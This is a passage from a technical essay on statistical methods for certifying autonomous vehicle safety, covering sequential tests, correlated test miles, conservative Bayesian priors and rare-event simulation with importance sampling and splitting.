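A developer who wants to decide along the way when to stop can use a sequential test, which allows for this from the start. One version compares two explanations of the record. Either the car's event rate is at the limit L, or it is a fraction q of the limit. After m miles and k dangerous decisions, the record is more probable under the lower rate by a factor of

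E = qᵏ × e^((1 − q)Lm)

The car passes as soon as E reaches 20. Suppose q is 0.1 and the limit is one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles. Then every 10,000 miles without a dangerous decision multiplies E by about 2.5, and every dangerous decision divides it by 10.

E behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the car is better than the limit. If the car is exactly at the limit, the bets are fair. A gambler who makes fair bets without borrowing has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. If the car is worse, the bets are unfavourable. The developer can therefore check E after every mile without raising the chance of a wrong pass above 5%. Statisticians call a quantity with this property an e-value.

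A car at a tenth of the limit always passes this test eventually, after 44,700 miles on average. The fixed test that allows one event takes 47,400 miles and fails such a car 8% of the time. But the developer has to choose q in advance, and with q at 0.1, a car at half the limit has only about an even chance of ever passing.

A confidence sequence avoids this choice. According to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), an ordinary confidence interval is valid at one sample size, while a confidence sequence is valid at all of them at once. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, derive one for event counts by averaging the ratio above over many possible rates. They wanted to detect quickly when a software change increases customer complaints or crash reports. In a simple setting,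 their formula is

M = k! × e^Λ / (1 + Λ)^(k + 1)

where Λ is the expected number of events over the miles driven so far. At any moment, the 95% upper bound is the largest Λ for which M is at most 20, divided by the mileage.

The table shows how far a car must drive to meet the limit of one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles.

| Dangerous decisions so far | Fixed test chosen in advance | Sequential test, q = 0.1 | Confidence sequence |
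|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 33,300 | 47,400 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 58,900 | 72,100 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,500 | 93,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 110,000 | 112,100 |

In the last two columns, the developer can move down a row each time an event occurs. Lindon and Kallus's bound also holds when the event rate changes over time, for example if driving is riskier at 8 a.m. than at midnight. The bound then applies to the average rate over the test, which matches the rate in service only if the test has the same mix of conditions as service.

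### What sequential testing saves in robotics

Robotics researchers usually compare two policies by running each a fixed number of times, often between 10 and 60. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a method that sets a maximum number of trials but lets the researcher stop once the evidence is sufficient. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

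*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) tested sequential methods on the results of a large robot manipulation study. The fixed plan was 200 trials per policy for each simulated task and 50 for each task on real robots. With pass-or-fail scores, sequential methods needed 25–35% fewer trials in simulation and 16–25% fewer on hardware. When the robots also received credit for partly completed tasks, the reductions were about 70% in simulation and 45% on hardware.

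Ranking many policies requires many comparisons, and the standard correction divides the permitted chance of error among them in advance. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes each comparison's share to the undecided ones once it has settled that comparison. This method needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than the standard correction.

We can't expect sequential methods to shorten a certification test for rare events as much. They save the most trials when one policy is clearly better and a fixed plan would keep running trials after the answer was known. No test with a 5% chance of wrongly passing a car whose rate of dangerous decisions is exactly at the limit can pass even a perfect car before 30,000 miles. Sequential methods are more useful for choosing between versions before certification. Partial credit could help there too, but an average score doesn't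 bound the rate of dangerous decisions. The robot methods also assume independent trials from an unchanging source, which is harder to arrange on the road than in a laboratory.

### Repeated attempts

Fresh miles prevent a developer from tuning its policy to a fixed test set, but they don't prevent it from trying until it gets lucky. Suppose ten successive versions are all exactly at the limit, and each gets a new test with a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

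1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The problem is worst when the versions make dangerous decisions at close to the permitted rate. If all ten make them at twice that rate, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

A regulator who sees only the successful test out of ten is in effect accepting the best of ten results, even if each version counts as a different car and each test is valid on its own. The data from the successful test contain no sign of the other nine, so the assessor has to look elsewhere, such as in the test cars' logs for miles driven under software hashes that don't belong to any registered test.

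An assessor can therefore require developers to register every attempt before the first mile and report every result. If a developer is allowed ten attempts, each can have a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing a car at the limit, which keeps the total chance at or below 5%. A clean test then takes 53,000 miles instead of 30,000. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the assessor can allow 2.5% for the first and 1.25% for the second, halving the allowance for each later attempt. A clean test would then take 36,900 miles on the first attempt, 43,800 on the second and 99,300 on the tenth.

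This schedule penalises a developer that releases many good versions. The method of Badithela and colleagues suggests letting the developer reuse a passing version's share of the 5% for the next version, so that only failed attempts use up their share.

The assessor could also require the developer to explain each failure and demonstrate the repair before trying again. This makes it less likely that ten successive versions will all be equally bad, but the correction is still needed. New software also raises the separate question of whether miles driven by earlier versions can count towards a later one.

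### Correlated miles

The mileage formulas assume that events are independent. If a car at the limit of one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles makes them in bursts of three, because whatever confuses it lasts for several encounters, it averages only one burst per 30,000 miles. Its chance of driving 30,000 miles without a dangerous decision is then e^(−1), or 37%, instead of the 5% it would be if the decisions were independent. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a test of 90,000 miles.

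Survey statisticians measure this kind of loss with the design effect. If cases come in groups of m, and any two cases in a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is higher than for independent cases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The variance of a group's total is the sum of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ times one variance. Dividing this sum by the sum of the m variances gives the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect.

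At ten decisions a second, a ten-second encounter contains 100 consecutive decisions. If their correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, and the 100,000 decisions in 1,000 encounters provide about as much information as 1,980 independent ones.

Repeated routes have a similar effect, even when the correlation is small. Suppose a fleet covers 30,000 miles by driving 30 ten-mile routes 100 times each, and two runs on the same route have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 5.95, so the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 500 independent runs. Driving each route ten times as often would raise that number only to about 590, and further repetition could never bring it above 600. Spreading the original 3,000 runs over 3,000 different routes would remove this loss at the same mileage. The design effect is only a rough guide when events are very rare, because it describes the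 variance of an average, not the chance of a clean test.

A fault shared by the whole fleet is part of the rate being measured, since every car runs the same software. It becomes a problem when all the cars encounter its trigger at once or not at all. Suppose the policy fails in snow, and it snows on one day in 100, independently of other days. If twenty cars finish their test in 13 days, there is an 88% chance that none of them encounters snow. If one car takes 260 days to drive the same total distance, the chance is only 7%.

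The assessor should therefore count units large enough to be roughly independent. If dangerous decisions cluster within an encounter, the unit should be the encounter. If a badly calibrated sensor affects everything until the car restarts, the unit should be the trip, and if weather matters most, it may have to be the day. The limit has to change with the unit. With five-mile trips, a limit of one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles becomes one per 2,000 trips. If a bad trip contains three dangerous decisions on average, at most one trip in 6,000 can be bad, so the test again requires 90,000 clean miles.

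If events cluster, more of them occur close together than chance would explain. Twelve independent events over 100 equally busy test days would produce 0.66 same-day pairs on average. If five of the twelve occur on one snowy day, that day alone produces ten pairs. The assessor can check locations and shared triggers in the same way.

An assessor who doesn't know how the cars' results are related can combine them cautiously by averaging their e-values. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that the average is a valid e-value even if the individual e-values depend on one another. Suppose 20 cars drive 1,665 clean miles each, 33,300 in total. In the sequential test above, each car has an E of 1.16. If the cars are independent, the assessor can multiply these values, which gives 20 and a pass. The average is only 1.16, which is almost no evidence,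 so nearly all the evidence in this test depends on treating the cars as independent.

Another approach allows each event to depend on the past. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) describes a test of the hypothesis that an event's probability, given everything that has happened so far, is always at least a set level. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the probability was below the level at some point, but a certificate needs the average probability to be below it.

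### When the assessor doubts independence

A record with no failures can't show whether failures would cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate how much an assessor's doubts about independence should matter. Their model has two unknowns: x, the probability that a test, such as a mile of driving, contains a failure, and λ, the probability that a test contains a failure if the previous test did. If λ equals x, the tests are independent, and if λ is larger, failures cluster. The correlation between consecutive tests is (λ − x)/(1 − x).

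Salako and Zhao then apply conservative Bayesian inference, which again starts from the least favourable view. In one example, a system completes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound on the failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35% chance that failures cluster, the bound is one in ten, about 2,000 times higher.

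The bound is so much higher because the least favourable view includes perfect correlation, in which either every test fails or none does. If results are perfectly correlated, 100,000 clean tests are as likely as one, so further clean tests can never rule it out. Salako and Zhao show that clean miles can even reduce confidence. In their car example, the developer aims for one fatal event per 10 billion miles, and the assessor wants to show that the rate is below one per 100 million. Over distances much longer than 10 billion miles, a clean record would be surprising even for a car that met its goal, but not for one whose results were perfectly correlated. No test fleet will drive that far, so in practice the main problem is that extra clean miles stop helping.

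A few failures can help, because a record with both failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach certainty as failure-free miles accumulate, but each failure greatly increases the distance required, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones. If the assessor starts out believing too strongly that failures cluster, no amount of driving helps. If a failure instead makes the next one less likely, this dependence usually makes little difference.

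Salako and Zhao point out that perfect correlation stands in for realistic problems, such as a test made up of easy cases or a detector that misses failures. In either case, the record would stay clean however long the test went on. A small correlation doesn't necessarily ruin a test. Salako and Zhao cite earlier work by Chen and Mills in which a modest positive correlation gave bounds close to those for independent tests. But Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that small departures from independence can change conservative results considerably. An assessor therefore needs evidence beyond the mileage count, such as known dangerous clips that reviewers caught and a comparison of test routes with real use.

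### Choosing routes and conditions

To match real use, the assessor of a taxi company's policy could draw test trips at random from customer requests, keeping each request's time and place. If a dispatcher cancels a test trip because of heavy rain, the car should make the trip later in similar rain.

Random selection can still leave too few night trips in a short test. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the driving into groups, or strata, and setting the mileage for each in advance. Suppose 20% of real miles are at night, and a car makes one dangerous decision per 40,000 miles by day and one per 2,000 at night. Its average is one per 8,300 miles, which exceeds the limit of one per 10,000. In a 30,000-mile test with 6,000 night miles, the car has a 2.7% chance of passing. If only 1,500 of those miles are at night, the chance rises to 23%.

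Reweighting corrects for the wrong mix by applying the real shares of driving to the rates measured in the test:

estimated rate = Σ wᵢ × kᵢ / mᵢ

Here wᵢ is the stratum's share of real miles, and kᵢ and mᵢ are its events and miles in the test. If the test has no events, this estimate is zero whatever the mix of miles, so the correction has to be applied to the bound. The 95% upper bound is then 3.0 times the largest value of wᵢ/mᵢ. With 28,500 clean miles by day and 1,500 at night, the largest value is 0.2/1,500, from the night miles, and the bound is one dangerous decision per 2,500 miles instead of one per 10,000. To meet the limit, the fleet needs another 4,500 clean miles at night.

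When some strata contain events, the assessor needs a bound on a weighted sum of Poisson counts. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) recommends the Gamma method, an established approximation. Simpler methods can fail when events are rare, and may give a negative lower bound on the rate.

Developers could instead choose routes where dangerous situations are common, to collect more events per mile. Betschinske and colleagues rate this approach poorly on validity and readiness for use. They rate sequential testing as ready, with moderate threats to validity, though they call all their ratings subjective. Extra miles in a dangerous stratum help set a separate limit there, but they don't replace miles in the other strata. With 15,000 miles by day and 15,000 at night, all without a dangerous decision, the bound on the overall rate is one per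 6,250 miles, which is worse than a proportional mix would give.

The assessor can detect easy miles by comparing the test log with customer trips by hour, weather, speed and type of junction. Cancelled test trips that cluster in bad weather are also a sign. Reweighting can correct only for differences that the assessor has recorded. If test drivers avoid difficult junctions at night, and the strata separate only day from night, the weighted rate will still be too low.

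## Add evidence from before the road test

The mileage formulas so far leave out what the assessor knew about the car before the road test. For example, the developer may have verified an emergency-braking monitor or built similar systems that worked. Bayesian inference lets an assessor include such evidence and calculate the probability that the event rate is below the limit, which a classical confidence level does not give. This probability depends on a prior, a probability distribution that describes the assessor's view of the rate before the test, and a test without failures does little to correct a bad prior.

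### Updating an event rate

For events per mile, the usual prior is a gamma distribution, whose density at rate r is proportional to r^(a − 1) × e^(−br). The probability of k events in m miles is proportional to rᵏ × e^(−rm). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, so the posterior, the assessor's view after the test, is also a gamma distribution:

Gamma(a, b) → Gamma(a + k, b + m)

The test adds its events to a and its miles to b. For n separate cases with k events, a beta prior updates the same way, from Beta(a, b) to Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

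Suppose an assessor starts with a = 1 and b = 10,000, which gives an average rate of one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles. After 20,000 clean miles, the posterior is Gamma(1, 30,000), with 95% of its probability below 3.0/30,000, or one per 10,000 miles. The classical test would need 30,000 clean miles to reach the same bound, so the prior shortens the road test by 10,000 miles.

Assessors who don't want to claim any prior knowledge often use a uniform prior (a = 1, b = 0) or the Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5, b = 0). After m clean miles, the 95% bound is 3.0/m with the uniform prior and 1.9/m with the Jeffreys prior. The car therefore needs 30,000 clean miles with the uniform prior, or about 19,000 with the Jeffreys prior, to meet a limit of one event per 10,000 miles. After 100 events, the two bounds would differ by only about 0.5%.

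The difference can be much larger. Suppose the limit is now one dangerous decision per million miles, and two assessors are both 90% confident that the rate is below one per 100 million. They differ only in how they distribute the remaining 10% over higher rates. The first spreads it evenly, up to one per mile, and becomes 95% confident that the rate is below the limit after two clean miles, because nearly all of the 10% was on implausibly high rates that two clean miles make less likely. The second puts all of it just above the limit and needs about 750,000 clean miles to reach the same confidence.

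### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing between such priors by using the one that gives the least confidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to cars, and Zhao and colleagues developed it further in 2020. The assessor states three numbers:

- ε, the engineering target, which is a rate well below the limit L
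- θ, the prior confidence that the true rate is at or below ε
- f, a floor that the rate can't be below, because of causes such as burst tyres that no software can prevent

Many priors fit these numbers. Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper proves that the worst one has only two points, with probability θ on a rate x and 1 − θ on a rate y. After k events in n miles, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

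θxᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [θxᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − θ)yᵏ(1 − y)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

where x lies between f and ε, and y is at or just above L. If more than one event in 1/L miles has occurred, y moves up to the observed rate k/n.

This is the worst case the three numbers allow because it makes the test result as improbable as possible if the car is good, and as probable as possible if it is bad. With no failures, higher rates make the result less probable. The worst case therefore puts the θ on ε, the highest rate allowed for a good car, and the rest just above L, where the rate barely breaks the limit. It puts nothing between ε and L, because any probability there would count in the car's favour.

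The assessor's evidence doesn't rule out that the car has one of exactly two rates. A claim that holds under this prior also holds under every other prior that fits the three numbers, so nobody has to believe that only two rates are possible.

### A test without failures

With no failures, x is ε and y is L. Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for the distance gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (L − ε)

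For a limit of one dangerous decision per million miles, a target of one per 100 million and θ = 0.9, the logarithm is 0.747 and the distance is 0.75 million miles. The table also shows the total distance if the car makes one dangerous decision, with a floor of one per 10¹⁵ miles.

| Method | Miles with no failure | Total miles with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.9 | 0.75 million | 21.5 million |
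| θ = 0.5 | 3.0 million | 23.7 million |
| θ = 0.1 | 5.2 million | 25.9 million |
| Classical test | 3.0 million | 4.7 million |

Prior confidence shortens this test only if θ is above about a half. At θ = 0.95, the assessor is already confident enough to need no test miles, so the method relies heavily on θ.

The required distance also grows as the limit approaches the target. With θ = 0.9 and a limit of one per 90 million miles, the conservative method requires about 670 million clean miles, while the classical test requires 270 million. No distance is enough to support a limit at or below the target, because the sceptic can put all of the probability θ on the target.

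### What one failure does

If worst-case confidence in the car reaches 95% after 0.75 million miles without a dangerous decision, and the car then makes one, that confidence falls to about two in 100 million.

A failure changes the worst prior. A failure is most surprising in a nearly perfect car, so the sceptic now moves the probability θ from the target rate to the floor of one failure per 10¹⁵ miles. A failure within the first million miles would be almost impossible at that rate, so the sceptic concludes that the car is bad. The car then needs another 20.7 million failure-free miles to restore the assessor's confidence.

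The floor now matters more than θ. Raising the floor to one failure per 10 billion miles reduces the total distance from 21.5 million miles to about 10 million. With no floor, the sceptic can assign the probability θ to a car that never fails. A single failure rules out that possibility, and no amount of further driving is then enough.

An assessor can soften this result by justifying more beliefs about the failure rate, such as a small probability that it lies near the floor. But even fairly detailed beliefs can require many more tests than a full prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025) took a uniform prior and kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of failure rate. They then calculated how many tests it would take to reach about 99% probability that the software will handle its next 46 tasks. The full uniform prior requires 4,602 tests without a failure, and the worst prior with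 the same three probabilities requires 46,861. With one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320.

### The comparison with RAND

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 per 100 million miles. They set a target 100 times lower and a floor of one death per 10¹⁵ miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers then requires 69 million miles without a death if θ is 0.9, and 476 million if it is 0.1. Kalra and Paddock's figure is 275 million.

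If deaths occur during the road test, the conservative method loses its advantage and needs more miles than the alternatives. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and one observed death, the paper gives 3.88 billion miles for the conservative method with θ = 0.9, 1.15 billion for a uniform prior and 243 million for the classical method. The classical figure is misleading, because a car exactly at the limit would average one death in 243 million miles, so one death over that distance is no evidence that the car is safer than the limit. The formula for a classical bound after one death gives 1.15 billion miles, the same as the uniform prior. With 43 deaths and a limit of 8.72 per billion miles, the conservative method needs 78.9 billion miles and the uniform prior 6.4 billion.

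The paper also considers a company that blames its first death on bad luck and asks to continue the test. The extra distance needed to restore the original claim depends on how far the cars had driven before the death. As that earlier distance becomes extremely long, the extra distance approaches 1/ε, or about 9 billion miles with this target.

### Assumptions that only look cautious

The most pessimistic prior for one question can be too optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues show this by comparing confidence in a limit with the expected event rate, which is the average of the possible rates weighted by their posterior probabilities. To raise this average, the sceptic puts some prior probability on a high rate, even though clean miles make that rate less probable. A high rate does little to lower confidence in a limit, because clean miles soon rule it out.

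In the example with a limit of one per million miles and θ = 0.9, suppose the car has driven 100,000 clean miles. The worst prior for the expected rate puts the remaining 10% probability on a rate of about one per 96,000 miles. An assessor who uses that prior to calculate confidence in the limit gets 96% and passes the car, although the true worst case is 91%. Using the worst prior for confidence in the limit to calculate the expected rate causes a larger error. It gives one per 10 million miles, but the true worst case is one per 2.5 million.

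Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a repair, it is safer to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count. In the example with a uniform prior, if the software fails on its 100th test, it needs 4,702 tests in total if the count restarts and 9,229 if the failure is kept.

Leaving out known detail can have the same effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss work by Peter Popov, who compared an assessment that modelled a car's operating modes separately with one that applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same car as a whole. The whole-car result was sometimes more optimistic, because the method is guaranteed to be conservative only relative to priors that use the same evidence and the same model of failures. That guarantee therefore doesn't protect an assessor who ignores correlated miles or logs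 that omit the type of failure.

### Where prior confidence can come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with a simple safety subsystem, such as a monitor without machine learning that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify it with conventional methods. The assessor then estimates what share of similar systems, verified the same way, turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. They lower this estimate to allow for doubts about the records, and can raise it if the monitor works without failure in simulation.

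For a learned policy, it is hard to extend a proof about the monitor to the whole car. Engineers may be able to prove that a monitor always brakes when the measured distance is too short. If the monitor gets that distance from the same perception network as the policy, the proof doesn't cover a pedestrian the network misses. A monitor with its own radar would support a higher θ, but the assessor would still need evidence that the radar detects what the cameras miss.

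Formal checks of a neural network have a similar limit. For some networks, engineers can prove that small changes to a given image don't change the output. Such a proof rules out some faults near the images they checked, but it doesn't show how often the car will meet images far from them.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose two ways to use experience with similar systems in aviation. One is to ask certifiers how many out of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives in the software standard DO-178C would ever fail because of the type of flaw those objectives address. The other is to count how many such systems have been in service without such a failure. They say both methods have weaknesses, and the 2014 paper only proposes experiments to test them.

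If there is a probability P that software has no dangerous faults, and faulty software fails with probability q on each use, the chance that it survives n uses is

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, so confidence that the software is free of faults supports long predictions. If P = 0.9 and a system has already worked for some distance without failing, then under the worst assumption about q it has a 97% chance of surviving the same distance again and a 93% chance of surviving ten times that distance. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion would put these chances at 50% and 9%.

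Rushby and colleagues use this to explain why regulators can approve an aircraft type after relatively few test flights. The regulator needs confidence only that a small fleet will be safe for its first months, and that fleet's record then supports a larger one. The same argument could support a gradual release of driverless cars, but only if it is credible to assign a prior probability of 0.9 to the system having no dangerous faults. That might be credible for a simple monitor, but not for a large learned policy, because its developers expect it to make some mistakes.

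A developer could also forecast the event rate from its own history. In 2019, Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted forecasting models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports. Their 2020 paper accepts such a forecast as a possible source of θ, but only after engineers have removed unnecessary takeovers from the data and added missed hazards. Predictions the models make with 99% confidence would also have to be right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked. Even then, the forecast can't show that the latest update is safe, because the update may have changed the trend.

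The floor also needs evidence. For the whole car, accident statistics for burst tyres and other hardware faults can support one. For a perception component, Salako and Muhammad point to a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which every detector made errors. This supports a floor above zero if the component and its conditions are similar enough to those in the comparison.

### Whether anyone can justify θ

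The case for using prior evidence is that ignoring it also leads to bad decisions. The classical test requires the same test distance for a car with a verified monitor as for one nobody has examined. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the conservative method because high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible level. Other industries already turn expert judgement into probabilities. The NUREG-1150 studies of nuclear risk, for example, used formal interviews with experts where data were scarce. Salako and Muhammad say such methods don't find a single correct θ but make the judgement easier to inspect and reproduce.

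The main objection is that most of the final confidence can come from θ rather than from the road test. In a zero-failure test of 0.75 million miles, a car exactly at the limit of one per million miles passes 47% of the time. If the evidence supported a θ of only 0.5, the worst-case confidence after that test would be 68% instead of 95%. With a θ of 0.1, it would be 19%. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor should repeat the calculation for every value of θ that experts can defend. If the car passes only at the top of that range, the assessor can't rely on the pass.

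A target of one failure per 100 million miles also looks impossible to support in advance. Reaching 90% confidence in it from failure-free driving alone would take 230 million miles, far more than the road test that this belief is meant to shorten. The assessor can choose an easier target. With θ still at 0.9, a target of one failure per 10 million miles raises the test distance only from 0.75 to 0.83 million miles. A target of one per 2 million miles is much easier to defend, and the 1.5 million miles of testing it requires is still half the classical distance.

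An easier target doesn't solve the shortage of similar systems. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such systems meet the target, an assessor would need a random sample of 29 that all meet it, each with a service record long enough to prove it. No developer has 29 comparable driving policies with records that long. θ may instead combine several kinds of evidence, including proofs and tests of parts, but then someone has to judge how much weight to give each kind. Zhao and colleagues say more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs.

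I therefore expect the evidence to rarely support a θ of 0.9 for a whole car that depends on a learned policy. Where it does, I expect the car will usually have a simple monitor with its own sensors and a long record.

An assessor who uses the method should fix θ, the target and the floor before the test, because a developer who has seen a clean record can easily overestimate how confident they were beforehand. Evidence used to set θ also can't be counted again in the test. If the assessor set θ at 0.9 partly because of the first 500,000 road miles, the test has to begin after those miles.

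## Estimate rare failures in simulation

In a simulator, a developer can run thousands of encounters at once without hurting anyone. The developer can also make dangerous situations more common than they are on the road, then correct for this when calculating the failure rate. This can reduce the number of runs needed a thousandfold, but the estimate will be far too low if the method misses some of the situations in which the policy fails. The methods below estimate the failure rate inside the simulator, and the next section covers whether it matches the rate on the road.

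### Plain random simulation

In plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, the developer draws n situations at random, in the same proportions as in real driving, and runs the policy once in each. If it fails k times, the estimated failure probability is k/n. If the true probability is p, the standard error relative to p is

√((1 − p) / (np))

For rare failures, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 100 million runs if the policy fails once in a million runs.

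Bounding the failure probability p takes fewer runs than estimating it. If three million runs produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is at most one in a million.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulating 2,000 short encounters with a commercial truck's driving system took 26 hours, or 47 seconds each. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years. At the paper's price of $1.20 an hour for a cloud machine, they would cost about $1.6 million. A large company could pay that once, but could hardly pay it for every software version and every type of situation.

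### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often than they occur and gives each of them a smaller weight. Let f(x) be the real probability of situation x and g(x) the probability with which the simulator draws it. The weight is w(x) = f(x)/g(x). If I(x) is 1 when the policy fails and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate from n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

The average of each term over draws from g is

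Σ g(x) × I(x) × f(x)/g(x) = Σ f(x) × I(x) = p

Because g cancels, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is p. This requires only that g give some probability to every situation in which the policy can fail.

Suppose another car cuts in tightly in one run out of 10,000, and the policy crashes in 1% of these runs and in no others. The failure probability is then one in a million. The developer instead simulates a tight cut-in in half of all runs, so each of those runs gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, 10,000 contain a tight cut-in and about 100 of them end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is one in a million, with a standard error of 10%. Plain simulation would need 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

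The estimate depends on f as well as the runs. If tight cut-ins are twice as common as the developer assumed, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. Salako and Muhammad note that these methods typically require a validated model of traffic.

The variance of the estimate is

[E(I × w²) − p²] / n

where E is the average over draws from g. Since the weights are squared, a few failures with large weights can dominate the variance. The ideal sampler draws only failures, in their real proportions. Every weight then equals p, and a single run gives the exact answer. To build this sampler, the developer would already have to know p and every situation in which the policy fails.

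Weights also become less stable in long runs, because each change the simulator makes to another driver's behaviour multiplies the weight by another factor. Suppose that factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The variance of the weight is about 1 after three changes and about five billion after 100. A sampler for long drives should therefore change other drivers' behaviour only at the few moments when it matters.

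### Cross-entropy search

The cross-entropy method, proposed by Reuven Rubinstein, moves the sampler towards the ideal one in steps:

1. Draw situations from the current sampler, starting with the real distribution, and score each run by how close it came to a failure. A common score is the shortest time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed.
2. Select the worst runs, for example the worst 10%. If more than 10% are failures, select all the failures.
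3. Weight each selected run by f/g and choose the sampler settings that make the weighted runs most probable.
4. Repeat until the selected runs are failures, then freeze the sampler and use new runs for the estimate.

In mathematical terms, the third step chooses the settings θ that maximise

Σ w(xᵢ) ln g_θ(xᵢ)

over the selected runs. This minimises the KL divergence, the measure of difference used in the PAC-Bayes bounds, between the sampler and an ideal sampler for the selected level of danger.

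Suppose a danger score has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the policy fails when the score exceeds 13.8, which happens once in a million runs. If the sampler is also exponential, the third step sets its mean to the weighted average of the selected scores. Ignoring random variation, the worst 10% of runs in the first round score above 2.3, and the new mean is 3.3. In the second round, the worst 10% score above 7.6, and the mean rises to 8.6. In the third round, about 20% of runs are failures, and selecting all of them raises the mean to 14.8. With this sampler, it takes about 1,850 runs to estimate the failure probability with a standard error of 10% of its value.

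The example is unusually easy because a single number determines whether the policy fails, and raising it always leads towards failure.

### Splitting

Splitting leaves the traffic model unchanged and makes copies of runs that are becoming dangerous. The developer sets a series of levels, such as times to collision of four, two and one seconds, with a crash as the last level. Whenever a run or copy reaches a new level before the crash, the simulator saves its state and starts several copies from there with new random numbers. The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares of runs that get from each level to the next.

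With six levels, each reached by a tenth of the runs that reached the one before, multiplying the fractions gives one in a million. If the stages were independent, a standard error of 10% would take about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) cites an early version of the method, RESTART, from 1994.

The simulator has to save the memory of the driving software as well as the positions of the cars. The simulation also needs some randomness after each restart, or every copy will repeat the original run. The score has to worsen gradually before a failure. Time to collision does not worsen before a car drives onto a flooded road, so splitting on that score would be no better than plain simulation at finding this failure.

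### Studies that estimate a rate

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, used importance sampling for cars that cut in. (Ding Zhao, who led this study, is not the Xingyu Zhao who led the work on road testing cited earlier.) They built their traffic model from 173,692 lane changes in which the gap between the cars was closing, out of 403,581 recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The car under test was a simple model with cruise control and automatic emergency braking, not a learned policy.

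They report that their method needed 2,000 to 20,000 times fewer miles than natural driving. For conflicts, in which the cars come too close, it needed 16.4 miles instead of 45,300. But the number of simulated lane changes fell only from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the reduction came from leaving out the 7.6 miles of driving between relevant lane changes. For crashes, which are rarer, the method needed about 4,000 miles instead of 47 million.

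The sampler for conflicts mainly shortened the gap between the cars, while the sampler for crashes mainly shortened the time to collision, which triggers the emergency brake. A sampler that produces many near misses may therefore work poorly for crashes.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested two learned policies. One relied mainly on lidar, and the other also used camera images. Each drove on two kilometres of simulated Californian motorway with five other cars, controlled by neural networks trained to imitate recorded traffic. The cross-entropy method adjusted both the cars' starting positions and speeds and 404 weights of the network that drove them. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a set threshold.

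The learned samplers produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. This gain is far smaller than in the lane-change study, partly because the events were more common and the sampler had about 500 quantities to adjust instead of two. Finding the sampler for the lidar policy took 500,000 runs, five times as many as the estimate that followed. The same method then took only 20,000 runs to find a sampler for the camera policy.

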